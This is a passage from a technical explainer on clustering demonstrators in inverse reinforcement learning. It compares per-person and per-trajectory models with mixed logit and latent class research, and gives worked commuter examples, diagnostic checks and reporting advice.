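They also tested their method on listening histories from the music service Last.fm. They took the ten users with the most listens, cut each user's history into 75 segments, and used the method to group the segments by user without user labels. The method put 45% of the segments in the wrong group when each segment had 100 steps, and 30% when each had 250. Their rule of thumb predicts about 14% for the longer segments, but it assumes known types and an exactly correct model, and neither assumption holds for real listeners. Most of the mistakes involved four users with similar tastes, which is what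 one would expect if the most similar pairs of users determine the error rate.

### The reward takes longer to learn than the label

A person's type can be almost certain while the estimate of the underlying reward is still imprecise. With ten trips, the probability of assigning the commuter to the wrong type is 1.6 in 100,000. Those ten trips alone give an estimate of 0.85 for the weight on quietness, with a standard error of about 0.22. Halving that standard error takes 40 trips in total.

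Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their method, which infers a reward from estimates of how small changes in an expert's behaviour would alter the expected total of each reward feature. If ω is the expert's true set of reward weights and ω̂ is the estimate from n trajectories, then the average distance between them satisfies

E‖ω̂ − ω‖ ≤ √[16·d·q·‖Σ‖ / (s²·n)].

The model of the expert's behaviour has d parameters, and there are q reward features. The estimated effects have covariance matrix Σ/n, so ‖Σ‖ measures their noise. The number s measures how clearly the true effects single out one set of weights. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of trajectories halves it.

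The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- the analyst knows the true covariance matrix, which in practice has to be estimated;
- the estimated effects are correct on average, although computing them requires a model of the expert's behaviour that the analyst usually has to fit to the same trajectories;
- only one set of non-negative weights that sum to one is consistent with the true effects, and the same holds for the corrected effects that the method computes.

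It doesn't assume that the noise is normally distributed. It covers one expert with one reward, so it gives no guarantee about how well the method sorts experts into types.

The bound is more useful for its rate of convergence than for its numerical value. Two sets of non-negative weights that each sum to one are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so a bound above that is uninformative. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent crossed a continuous grid with three reward features, and the model of its behaviour had about 162 parameters. If ‖Σ‖ and s² were equal, the bound would not fall below √2 until there were almost 3,900 trajectories. In the simulation, 30 trajectories were enough to recover the weights almost exactly.

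Their test of clustering used the grid with puddles, with K = 2 and between 5 and 100 trajectories per agent. The true weights on the goal, the puddles and the other cells were (1, 1, 1) for one type and (1, 10, 1) for the other. They averaged the results over 20 runs and plotted clustering accuracy without listing scores. Their method sorted the agents more accurately than the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, and it took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the older one.

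More trajectories from one person don't always make that person easier to place. The agent that always set off upwards may have needed another agent's data because its own behaviour was consistent with several sets of weights, which would violate the theorem's third assumption. If so, more trajectories of the same kind would have helped little.

### When some people supply more trajectories than others

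The calculations so far assume that everyone records the same number of trips. If half the commuters record one trip and half record ten, the average is 5.5, and a commuter with 5.5 trips would be misplaced about 0.1% of the time. But the group's actual error rate is 4.9%, and nearly all the errors are among commuters with one trip. An even spread of trips is therefore much better than a high average for placing people correctly.

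People with many trips also have more influence on the fitted rewards, whether the analyst clusters trajectories or demonstrators. Suppose one cluster contains a commuter with 100 trips and p = 0.75, and ten commuters with five trips each and p = 0.65. Both models fit p ≈ 0.72 to the cluster because they multiply the probabilities of all 150 trips, while the average over the eleven people is 0.66. The fitting step used by Ramponi and colleagues weights each agent by the probability that it belongs to the type, multiplied by its number of trajectories.

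The per-person model measures a cluster's size by counting people, while the per-trajectory model counts trajectories. Suppose that ten commuters prefer quiet roads and ten prefer fast ones. One commuter who prefers fast roads records 100 trips, and everyone else records five. With correct labels, the per-person model counts ten people in each cluster. The per-trajectory model counts 50 trips in the quiet-road cluster and 145 in the fast-road cluster, so it estimates that 74% of the population prefers fast roads. A stranger's trip with five quiet roads and five fast ones then has about a 74% probability of being assigned to the fast-road type. In the per-person model, the active commuter's extra trips don't affect a stranger's label through the prior, but they can still affect it through the fitted reward.

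The analyst could give everyone equal influence on the reward by dividing each person's log-likelihood by their number of trips. If a type is meant to be a group of people who share one exact reward, this uses the data inefficiently, because one commuter's single trip counts as much as another's hundred trips combined. Equal weights describe the average member better if the members are only meant to be similar, with slightly different rewards, as in the example with 0.65 and 0.75.

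People with little data may also form a cluster of their own. In the Twitter study by Ramponi and colleagues, the three clusters had four, six and four accounts. The cluster of six had most of its weight (0.65) on the time since the last repost, and its accounts followed few others and seldom reposted anything. The researchers assumed that each account saw a random 1% of the posts by the accounts it followed, so these six probably supplied the fewest trajectories. If so, their labels have the weakest evidence in the study, and we can't check how many are right because the true types are unknown.

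## What have studies of repeated choices found about the same decision?

Economists face the same decision when one household or traveller makes several choices. The model by Krueger and colleagues, which gives each motorist one label for a whole series of route choices, comes from this literature. Mixed logit is a more common model there. It lets taste weights vary continuously, often according to a normal distribution, so it measures how much tastes differ without dividing people into types.

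### One taste per person or one per choice

Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, studied which appliances households chose when energy utilities offered rebates or loans on efficient models. Let y_it be person i's choice on occasion t, w a set of taste weights, and f(w) the distribution of those weights. If each person keeps one set of weights, the probability of all their choices is

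∫ [∏_t P(y_it | w)] f(w) dw.

If each choice has its own weights, it is

∏_t ∫ P(y_it | w) f(w) dw.

The difference is the same as between the per-person and per-trajectory models, with an integral over tastes in place of the sum over types.

Revelt and Train give two reasons to prefer mixed logit to standard logit, in which everyone has the same tastes. In standard logit, the relative popularity of two appliances can't depend on which others are on sale. Both formulas remove this restriction by letting tastes vary. Mixed logit can also account for the correlation between one customer's choices, but only if the customer keeps the same tastes from one choice to the next.

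Suppose 100 commuters each face the same kind of junction on ten separate days, and half of them always have p = 0.7 while the rest always have p = 0.3. At the true values, the model with one taste per person fits better than the model with a fresh taste for every choice, with a log-likelihood about 35 higher on average. With only two choices per commuter, the gain is about 1.3.

The estimate of how much tastes vary worsens even more, because it is impossible to tell from unlinked single choices at one kind of junction whether tastes differ at all. The steps of a trajectory are already linked, so the economists' case for linking choices applies most strongly to short trajectories.

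### Variation within people

Hess and Rose (2009), in *Allowing for intra-respondent variations in coefficients estimated on repeated choice data*, questioned the assumption that a person's tastes stay constant. They added a second layer of variation to mixed logit. Each person has usual weights w, and each choice adds a deviation v with its own distribution h(v):

∫ ∏_t [∫ P(y_it | w + v) h(v) dv] f(w) dw.

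This formula reduces to the one with a single taste per person if the deviations are always zero, and to the one with a new taste for each choice if everyone has the same usual weights.

On data from a stated-choice survey, in which people choose between hypothetical routes, the model performed better than the version with constant tastes. This is evidence against treating every respondent as perfectly consistent, but it doesn't show why tastes varied. The same person may weigh travel time differently after learning how the survey works, or may pay less attention to the later questions.

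Hess and Giergiczny (2015) looked more closely at the cause, using a survey about wetland conservation in Belarus. Again, the best model allowed variation both between and within people. Variation within people could be especially high for attributes they didn't know well, and Hess and Giergiczny interpret it mainly as uncertainty. A respondent who has never thought about a feature of a wetland may value it highly in one question and hardly at all in the next, even though their aims haven't changed.

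They also found that letting only the scale of the weights change between questions didn't recover this variation. Lowering a tired commuter's β also changes only the scale, so it would miss the kind of inconsistency they found, where some weights vary much more than others.

If a commuter's trips fall into two clusters that differ mainly in the weight on an unfamiliar feature, such as a new toll, the commuter may still be working out what avoiding the toll is worth. In that case the difference should shrink as the commuter gains experience, whereas if the clusters reflected two established aims, both types of trip would keep recurring.

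### How well can the two kinds of variation be told apart?

Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, tested several estimation methods on simulated data, using 31 forms of taste variation, several data sets for each, and more than 16,000 estimation runs. When tastes varied only between people, all the methods captured the variation if the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied from choice to choice, the methods were much less reliable at separating the two kinds of variation, and only the most computationally demanding method did so adequately.

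Part of the difficulty comes from having only one choice per occasion. Suppose half of all commuters usually prefer quiet roads and half usually prefer fast ones, but each has the opposite preference on one trip in four, at random. The table compares these commuters with three other populations by how often two choices are both for quiet roads, first when the choices come from the same trip and then when they come from two trips by the same commuter.

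| Population | Same trip | Different trips, same commuter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady, p = 0.7 or 0.3 | 29% | 29% |
| Usual preference on three trips in four | 29% | 26% |
| New preference drawn for every trip | 29% | 25% |
| Steady, p = 0.6 or 0.4 | 26% | 26% |

If every trip has only one choice, the "same trip" column is unavailable, and the second and fourth populations produce the same data. Recording more people or trips won't distinguish them. With at least two choices per trip and two trips per person, the two columns together distinguish all four populations.

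Surveys partly avoid this problem by changing the options from question to question. Suppose some junctions offer a road that is twice as quiet. A commuter who usually prefers quiet but changes on one trip in four takes this road 67% of the time, while a steady commuter with p = 0.6 takes it 69% of the time. This gap is so small that it reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,200 choices at such junctions. The gap also depends on the exact shape of the logit formula.

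Trajectories therefore have an advantage over single choices for this purpose. The advantage disappears if the reward can change at any step, because each step is then a separate occasion. It weakens if habit or traffic, rather than the reward, makes consecutive steps alike.

Estimating tastes that vary between a person's trips takes more computation in IRL than in mixed logit. If a program averages over 200 possible sets of usual weights for a person and, for each set, over 200 deviations on each of ten trips, it has to evaluate 400,000 rewards for that person, compared with 200 if tastes are constant. In mixed logit, each evaluation is a short formula, but in IRL each new reward generally requires solving a planning problem. Giving each person their own mixing weights over K shared rewards takes much less computation, because the program solves only K planning problems each time it updates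 the rewards, however many people there are.

Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, proposed a different way to reduce the computation. They note that the usual simulation method becomes slow as the sample grows and can perform poorly when the likelihood has several peaks. They extend a Bayesian procedure that let tastes vary only between people, so that tastes can also vary between one person's choices. Bayesian samplers of this kind draw individual tastes as unknowns, which avoids recomputing the full average over tastes for every candidate set of parameters. An IRL version would still need to plan under each reward it draws.

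### Better fit and better predictions

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, compared models with and without random variation in tastes, using theoretical arguments and two case studies, one with real choices and one with stated choices. Mixed logit and latent class models, which include this variation, usually fit the data better but didn't forecast choices or market shares better. The only exception was when the forecasts used conditional distributions, which update the distribution of tastes for each person based on that person's observed choices.

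The commuter example fits this pattern. A single reward already predicts the overall share of quiet roads correctly. Adding types improves the forecast for a new trip only if the model uses that commuter's earlier trips, which the per-person model does, unlike the per-trajectory model.

Revelt and Train's work includes both kinds of forecast. In an earlier paper about refrigerators, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, they simulated customers' choices under different loan programs and predicted that zero-interest loans would be more cost-effective for the utility than rebates. That forecast concerns customers in general. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, about households choosing an electricity supplier, they argue that knowing individual customers' tastes helps predict their choices in new situations and find groups with similar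 tastes.

A per-trajectory model can also base its forecast on the early steps of a trajectory, which can help to predict the later ones, even for a demonstrator it has not seen before. A single choice has no earlier steps, so the finding by Hess and van Cranenburgh probably understates what a per-trajectory model can do partway through a trip. The finding applies more directly to predictions made before the trip starts.

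### Simulations that ignore who belongs together

Researchers in education and psychology study a similar problem with latent class models, which are mixture models for survey answers or test results. Their data often consist of students grouped by school, and they examine what happens when the analyst treats students from the same school as unrelated. In IRL, a school is like a demonstrator, a student is like a trajectory, and the student's answers are like the choices in that trajectory.

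In *The Impact of Ignoring the Level of Nesting Structure*, Park and Yu (2016) simulated individuals who each gave 12 yes-or-no answers, like a trip past 12 junctions. Each individual belonged to one of two or three classes, and each group of individuals belonged to one of two or three clusters that differed in how common the classes were. In one setting, 80% of the individuals in groups from one cluster were in the first class, compared with 20% in groups from the other. This is an intermediate model with personal mixing weights, except that only two or three sets of weights exist.

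The simulations used 50 or 100 groups, with 10, 20 or 50 individuals in each, and varied how distinct the classes and clusters were. There were 192 conditions, with 100 data sets each. With the number of classes set to its true value, the grouped model put 92.5% of individuals in the right class on average, and the model that ignored groups put 90.1%. Ignoring the groups caused almost no bias in the estimated answer probabilities but increased their standard errors by about 5%.

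The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the published settings. In half of the conditions, the answer probabilities were 60% and 40%. With two equally common classes and 12 such answers, an analyst who ignores the groups can get at most about 75% of the labels right. An average above 90% over all conditions therefore seems too high, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

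A calculation with the same settings shows when ignoring who made a trip matters. It assumes that the two reward types are equally common overall, but each commuter has one on 80% of trips and the other on 20%. The table gives the share of 12-choice trips that are mislabeled when the rewards are known. "History" means knowing which type the commuter usually has, and the last column gives the share mislabeled when every trip is assigned that type.

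| Share of quiet roads under the two types | Separate labels, no history | Separate labels, with history | One label per commuter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 20% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 60% and 40% | 25% | 16% | 20% |

Separate labels that use the commuter's history are the most accurate in both rows. When trips are informative, separate labels are almost always right even without the history, and one label per commuter is much worse. When trips are weak evidence, one label per commuter does slightly better than separate labels without history. Park and Yu didn't test a model with one label per group, so their results support including the groups but not forcing all members of a group into one class.

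The absence of bias in their estimates has a simple explanation. Let ρ_lm be the share of type m among the trips of people of kind l, and let λ_l be the share of people of that kind. The probability of a single trip x is

Σ_l λ_l Σ_m ρ_lm · P(x | R_m) = Σ_m π_m · P(x | R_m), where π_m = Σ_l λ_l · ρ_lm.

The right-hand side is an ordinary mixture with the same rewards, so ignoring who made each trip doesn't distort those rewards or require additional types. The analyst loses information but still has a correct description of individual trips.

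This argument fails if people of the same type have slightly different rewards. Chen (2008), in *The Impact of Ignoring a Level of Nesting Structure*, simulated growth mixture models, which sort individuals by how a measurement changes over time, and left out the highest level of grouping. This made the labels and the estimates of the classes' typical values less accurate, and the model overestimated variation at the lower levels. These errors grew with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

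Chen's results probably differ from Park and Yu's because Chen's groups differed in how members of the same class answered. In Park and Yu's simulation, a group affected only which class its members belonged to. Variation within a class is more like having some quiet-loving commuters with p = 0.65 and others with p = 0.75, and a per-trajectory model may treat the differences between these commuters as differences between trips.

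### Does ignoring the groups change the number of classes?

Park and Yu also tested model selection with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They compared the true grouped model with ungrouped models of two, three and four classes. The grouped model had the best score in 86.7% of the data sets. The rate was 100% when the clusters were distinct and 73.5% when they were less distinct. The rate rose from 80.7% with 10 individuals per group to 93.3% with 50.

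Park and Yu describe this as evidence that ignoring the groups makes BIC perform poorly. But the grouped model was always among the candidates, and selecting an ungrouped model counted as a failure even if it had the right number of classes. The result shows that BIC can usually detect grouping when the correct grouped model is available, but not how many classes BIC would select if the analyst considered only ungrouped models, which is what matters for counting types.

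Chen listed the effect of a wrong number of classes as an open question. Masyn, Bettencourt and Musci (2017), in *Multilevel Latent Class Enumeration and Cross-Level Measurement Invariance*, wrote that no study had specifically examined how nested data affect the number of classes. They expected that a mismatch between model and data could produce too many classes or too few. Applied researchers more often worry about too many. For example, *Exposure patterns among Coast Guard responders to the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* warns that responders who served at the same place and time may have been alike in ways that the model ignored, which could have inflated the number of classes.

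*The Role of Class Separation in Class Enumeration for Latent Profile Analysis with Nested Data*, a conference paper from April 2026, addresses the question more directly. It simulates 12,000 data sets, each with three true classes, 1,000 individuals in 40 groups, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 or 0.25. In the preliminary findings, a model of both individuals and groups consistently finds three classes when they are well separated. A common shortcut, which keeps the ungrouped model but adjusts its standard errors for grouping, occasionally finds too many. Ignoring the groups gives biased class shares and standard errors that are too small, whereas Park and Yu's standard errors were too large.

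The shortcut's extra classes suggest that per-trajectory models could also produce too many, because correcting the standard errors still leaves the model without information about which observations belong together. Treating related observations as independent also exaggerates the amount of evidence. For example, with 25 individuals per group and an intraclass correlation of 0.25, 1,000 individuals give about as much information about an overall average as 143 independent ones.

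The intraclass correlation for trajectories depends on their length. Suppose half of the quiet-loving commuters have p = 0.65 and half have p = 0.75. This difference accounts for about 1% of the variance in the share of quiet roads when each trip has one choice, 11% when each has ten, and 55% when each has 100. Small differences between people of the same type are therefore a problem for a per-trajectory model mainly when trips are long.

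## How can an analyst choose the unit and check the choice?

The choice depends mainly on how many trajectories each person supplied, whether a person's reward is likely to change, and whether the analyst knows who produced each trajectory. The analyst can use the table to pick a model to fit first.

| Identities | Trajectories per person | Expected reward | First model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
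| Unknown | Unknown | Constant within a trajectory | Per-trajectory |
| Known | One | Constant within a trajectory | Either, since they are identical |
| Known | A few | Stable | Per-person |
| Known | A few | Changes between trajectories | Per-trajectory if one trajectory is enough to recognise a reward, otherwise personal mixing weights with κ set in advance |
| Known | Many | Stable | Per-person |
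| Known | Many | Changes, or unclear | Personal mixing weights |
| Partly known | Several for the known people | Stable | Per-person for the known people, then label the anonymous trajectories |
| Any | Any | Changes within a trajectory | Label steps or segments |

Suppose that twenty commuters record their trips with an app, and a roadside camera adds 200 anonymous trips. If the analyst treats each anonymous trip as a separate person, the model has 220 people to cluster, and the anonymous trips dominate the cluster sizes. Some people may also be counted more than once. It is safer to fit the clusters to the twenty known commuters, hold the rewards fixed, and then assign each anonymous trip separately to an existing cluster or a new one.

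Arora and Doshi describe a method by Michini and co-workers for rewards that change within a trajectory. It uses a Chinese restaurant process to divide each trajectory into pieces, without fixing their number in advance, and gives each piece a reward. The likelihood takes a lot of computation when trajectories are long. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead fixes the number of rewards and models the switches between them with a Markov chain, so the current reward helps to predict the next one.

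### Do one person's trajectories land together?

After a per-trajectory fit, the analyst can bring the identities back and count how often two trajectories by the same person share a cluster. If person i has M_i trajectories with labels z_ij, the together-share is

T = Σ_i Σ_{j<l} 1[z_ij = z_il] / Σ_i M_i(M_i − 1)/2,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A sampler produces many groupings, so it is better to replace 1[·] with the proportion of groupings in which the two trajectories share a cluster. Chaumeny and colleagues call the table of these proportions the posterior similarity matrix. The check needs only cluster labels, so it also works for methods such as that of Mone and colleagues, which group trajectories before inferring any rewards.

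T can be high just because one cluster contains nearly everything. The analyst therefore shuffles the identities among the trajectories, keeping each person's number of trajectories the same, and recomputes T. For n trajectories in clusters of sizes n_k, the average after shuffling is

Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If b of B shuffles give a T at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) uses this formula to test whether recordings from wearable devices predict a person's health, and shows that every step that uses the shuffled labels must be repeated for each shuffle. A per-trajectory fit doesn't use identities, so the analyst can fit the model once, unless they chose α by how well the clusters matched the people.

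Alve also recommends shuffling within blocks when the data have a known structure. If some commuters live north of a river and others south, their trips may cluster by neighbourhood, and shuffling only among neighbours removes that effect.

In Choi and Kim's Mario Bros. data, 8 of the 12 pairs of games by the same player (67%) share a cluster, compared with 17% of all 66 pairs. With these cluster sizes, no reassignment of the games to players could put more than 8 same-player pairs in shared clusters, and only about 1 in 1,900 reassignments would reach 8. The clusters therefore contain a lot of information about who was playing, even though the model divided the games of two of the four players between clusters.

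The share of same-person trip pairs that get the same most probable label can be below 100% even if nobody's reward changes. With commuter types p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 and ten choices per trip, the share is 82% for commuters whose preference never changes, 58% for those who have their usual preference on three days in four, and 50% for those who have each preference on half their days. The analyst can find the share to expect from people whose rewards don't change by simulating such people from the fitted rewards.

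The check says nothing if everyone has the same type, because shuffling then makes no difference.

### Does a person vary more than one reward predicts?

After a per-person fit, the analyst can compare the variation between a person's trajectories with what the fitted reward predicts. For a commuter with y_j quiet roads on trip j, an average of ȳ, and a fitted probability p̂, the statistic is

X² = Σ_j (y_j − ȳ)² / [H·p̂(1 − p̂)].

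If the commuter's reward is steady, X² roughly follows a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. A much larger value is a sign of the excess variance that switching produces. The statistic uses deviations from the commuter's own average, rather than from H·p̂, so that small lasting differences between people of one type don't inflate it.

Most IRL problems have no simple formula for the predicted variance. The analyst can instead choose a summary of each trajectory, such as the total of one reward feature, and simulate trajectories under the fitted reward from the same starting states. The variance of the simulated summaries then replaces H·p̂(1 − p̂).

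The next table shows both checks for four commuters, each with five trips of ten choices. Ann, Ben and Cal are steady, and Dee switches between the two rewards. Suppose the per-trajectory model has found one cluster for trips with six or more quiet roads and another for trips with four or fewer. The per-person model, with α = 1 and a uniform base distribution for p, most probably puts Ann and Cal together and gives Ben and Dee a cluster each. The fitted values of p for these three clusters are 0.69, 0.26 and 0.50.

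| Commuter | Quiet roads per trip | Pairs together | Variance between trips | Predicted variance | Chance of this much variance if steady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 7, 9, 6, 7, 8 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 66% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 10 of 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Cal | 8, 6, 7, 4, 7 | 6 of 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 37% |
| Dee | 8, 3, 2, 9, 3 | 4 of 10 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

Across all four commuters, the together-share is 75%, compared with 48% after shuffling. Only 0.75% of shuffles give a share that high, so knowing who made a trip helps predict its cluster.

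Ann passes both checks because her five trips share a cluster and vary no more than one reward predicts. Dee fails both, since her trips share a cluster no more often than five randomly drawn trips usually would, and their variance is four times what one reward predicts. The per-person model has given her a type with p = 0.5, but she never has that reward.

Cal's case shows why it helps to run both checks. The per-trajectory model splits his trips, but their variance is close to the predicted value, so the split is probably spurious.

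The variance check can miss switching when there are few trips. At the 5% level, it would detect a half-and-half commuter roughly 45% of the time with five trips and 70% with ten. Summing the statistic over everyone can also miss a switcher. In this example, the four values sum to 26.2 with 16 degrees of freedom. If everyone were steady, a total at least that large would have a 5.1% chance, so the combined test narrowly misses Dee at the 5% level. It is better to test each person separately and adjust for the number of tests. Dee's p-value is below 1% even after multiplying by four.

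### Known people and new people

An analyst can test either model by predicting held-out data, but the result depends on which data the analyst holds out. Holding out some of each commuter's trips tests how well the model predicts another trip by a commuter whose other trips are in the training data. To test how well the types describe new people, the analyst can hold out all the trips of some commuters.

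For a new trip x by a known commuter i, the per-person model predicts

Σ_k P(c_i = k | i's earlier trips) · P(x | R_k),

while the per-trajectory model replaces the first factor with the cluster's share of all trips, n_k/n. (Both formulas leave out the small chance of a new cluster.) If the commuter is steady and has many earlier trips, the per-person model's log-probability for the next trip is 0.47 higher on average, which makes the trip about 1.6 times as probable. For a half-and-half commuter whom the per-person model has given a type with p = 0.5, the per-trajectory model is ahead by 0.35.

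A held-out commuter's trips need a joint score. The per-person model gives them the probability

Σ_k (m_k/N) · P(x₁ | R_k) · … · P(x_M | R_k),

and the per-trajectory model gives them the product of its predictions for the separate trips. For five trips by a steady commuter, the per-person model is ahead by about 1.7 log units. It has no advantage on the first trip but learns from each one. If the analyst scored each trip as though it came from a different stranger, the two models would do equally well whenever they had the same rewards and shares.

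A random split over trajectories usually puts some of each person's trips in both the training and test sets. If one commuter avoids a bridge that everyone else uses, the model can fit a cluster to that commuter's training trips and predict their test trips very well. That accuracy doesn't show how well the model would predict a new commuter's trips. This leak affects per-trajectory models too, because the fitted reward can reflect a person's habits even when the data doesn't identify them.

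*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this effect in a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The probability that the classifier ranked a randomly chosen patient's recording above a healthy person's was 0.89 when one person's recordings could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.69 when they could not. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) treats a large gap of this kind as a warning sign and recommends splitting the data by person.

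Cutting a long record into pieces creates the same risk. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), on identifying drones from their radio signals, points out that a train-test split within one recording measures how well a model fits that recording. The estimate's reliability depends on the number of independent recordings, not the number of pieces.

Splitting by person also has a drawback. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) reports an objection by Little and co-workers that when people differ greatly, the training set may not represent the people in the test set. A poor score can then mean that the training data had too little variety. The Mario Bros. data are an extreme case because each style has only one player, so holding out a player removes that style from the training set.

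To separate the two explanations, Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffle the disease labels across people, giving all of a person's records the same label, and retrain the classifier. If it still predicts the labels of test records better than chance, it must be recognising people, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to disease.

When comparing two models on held-out data, the analyst should sum the differences in log-probability for each person and treat people, not trips, as the independent observations. In Alve's simulations with no real effect, tests that treated every stretch of a recording as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of data sets, instead of the intended 5%. Resampling whole people reduced the rate to between 10% and 17%, which is still too high because resampling the scores ignores the uncertainty from fitting the model.

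### Comparing marginal likelihoods

A Bayesian comparison uses each model's marginal likelihood for the whole data set, averaged over groupings as well as rewards. If the analyst considers the two models equally plausible in advance, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor, as *Dirichlet Process Parsimonious Mixtures for clustering* (2015) explains:

BF = P(all trajectories | per-person model) / P(all trajectories | per-trajectory model).

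If the rewards are already known and the two types are equally common, each commuter contributes a separate factor:

[½·∏_j P(x_j | R_A) + ½·∏_j P(x_j | R_B)] / ∏_j [½·P(x_j | R_A) + ½·P(x_j | R_B)].

With p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, Ann's and Ben's trips each favour the per-person model by about 13 to 1, and Cal's favour it by about 2 to 1 despite the odd trip. Dee's trips favour the per-trajectory model by about 4,800 to 1. Together, the four commuters' trips favour the per-trajectory model by 16 to 1, even though the trips of three commuters favour the per-person model. The analyst should look at each commuter's factor before choosing one model for everyone. Data like these are a good reason to try personal mixing weights.

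Marginal likelihoods are hard to compute when the rewards are unknown. *Evidence estimation in finite and infinite mixture models and applications* (Hairault, Robert and Rousseau, 2022) explains one difficulty for finite mixtures. The K clusters can be numbered in K! equivalent ways, and a sampler often visits only one of them. A popular method then underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of K!, which is 6 for three clusters and 120 for five. If one model had three clusters and the other five, this error alone would change the Bayes factor 20-fold.

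For Dirichlet process mixtures, Hairault and colleagues propose an estimator that allows a gamma prior on α instead of requiring a fixed value. They note that few methods exist for these mixtures and that analysts often use the models without considering alternatives. In IRL, every candidate reward also requires planning, so held-out prediction will often be the more practical comparison.

With the same α, the per-trajectory model has a higher expected number of types than the per-person model because it clusters more items, so the two priors aren't comparable. For twenty commuters with five trips each, lowering α from 1 to about 0.58 in the per-trajectory model makes the expected numbers equal. But it also raises the prior probability that two different commuters' trips share a type to 63%, compared with 50% in the per-person model. One parameter can't match both quantities, so the analyst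 should run the comparison twice, matching a different quantity each time. If the preferred model changes, the data aren't enough to choose between the two.

*Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Lee, 2026) recommends choosing the prior on α by stating how many clusters to expect among the actual number of units and how uncertain that expectation is. It also suggests checking whether the prior implies that one cluster will dominate. A common default, a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, gives an expected 4.8 clusters for 100 units and a 59% chance that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a cluster that makes up more than half the population.

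### What to report

A count of types is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the unit that received a label, and how the analyst cut long records into trajectories;
- the number of people N, the number of trajectories M for each person or its range, and the number of steps H;
- α or its prior, with the number of clusters it implies for that many units;
- the number of people and the number of trajectories in each cluster;
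- how many people have trajectories in more than one cluster, with the together-share before and after shuffling;
- for any held-out score, whether the test trajectories came from known or new people.

For the four commuters, the per-trajectory fit puts 11 trips by three people in one cluster and nine trips by three people in the other. The counts of people add up to six because Cal and Dee each have trips in both clusters.

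Reporting the number of clusters under at least one other prior is also worthwhile, because readers can't tell from a single count how much it reflects the prior. Lee simulated 100 schools whose effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components. When the data were noisy, the default prior gave an average of about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. With 30 components and a prior that expected 30, the average was about 25, so the count mostly reflected the prior.

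Many papers also report the adjusted Rand index, the agreement score used earlier on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It compares the pairs that share a cluster with the pairs that share a reference label:

ARI = (S − E) / [½(A + B) − E].

Here A is the number of pairs that share a cluster, B is the number that share a reference label, and S is the number that share both. The value of S expected by chance is E = A·B/(number of all pairs).

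An analyst can use either people or reward types as the reference labels, and the two can give very different scores. For the four commuters, the same two clusters score 0.80 against the true type of each trip and 0.23 against the people. With twenty steady commuters, five trips each and two equally common types, a model that recovered the types perfectly would score 0.08 against the people. A model that gave every commuter a separate cluster would score 1 against the people and 0.08 against the types.

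Katupilla and Lakshminath score their clusters against reward types, while Choi and Kim score theirs against players. Each player in the Mario Bros. data has a different style, so these two reference labelings agree unless a player changed style. In a study with many people per type, the score means little unless it is reported with the reference used.

A high score doesn't guarantee the correct number of clusters either. In one comparison by Katupilla and Lakshminath, there were two true types, but a run that found four clusters scored 0.67 and a run that found three scored 0.46. On gene data with seven known cell types, Chaumeny and colleagues obtained between 8 and 59 clusters, depending on the model and the summary method, while the adjusted Rand index stayed between 0.33 and 0.38.
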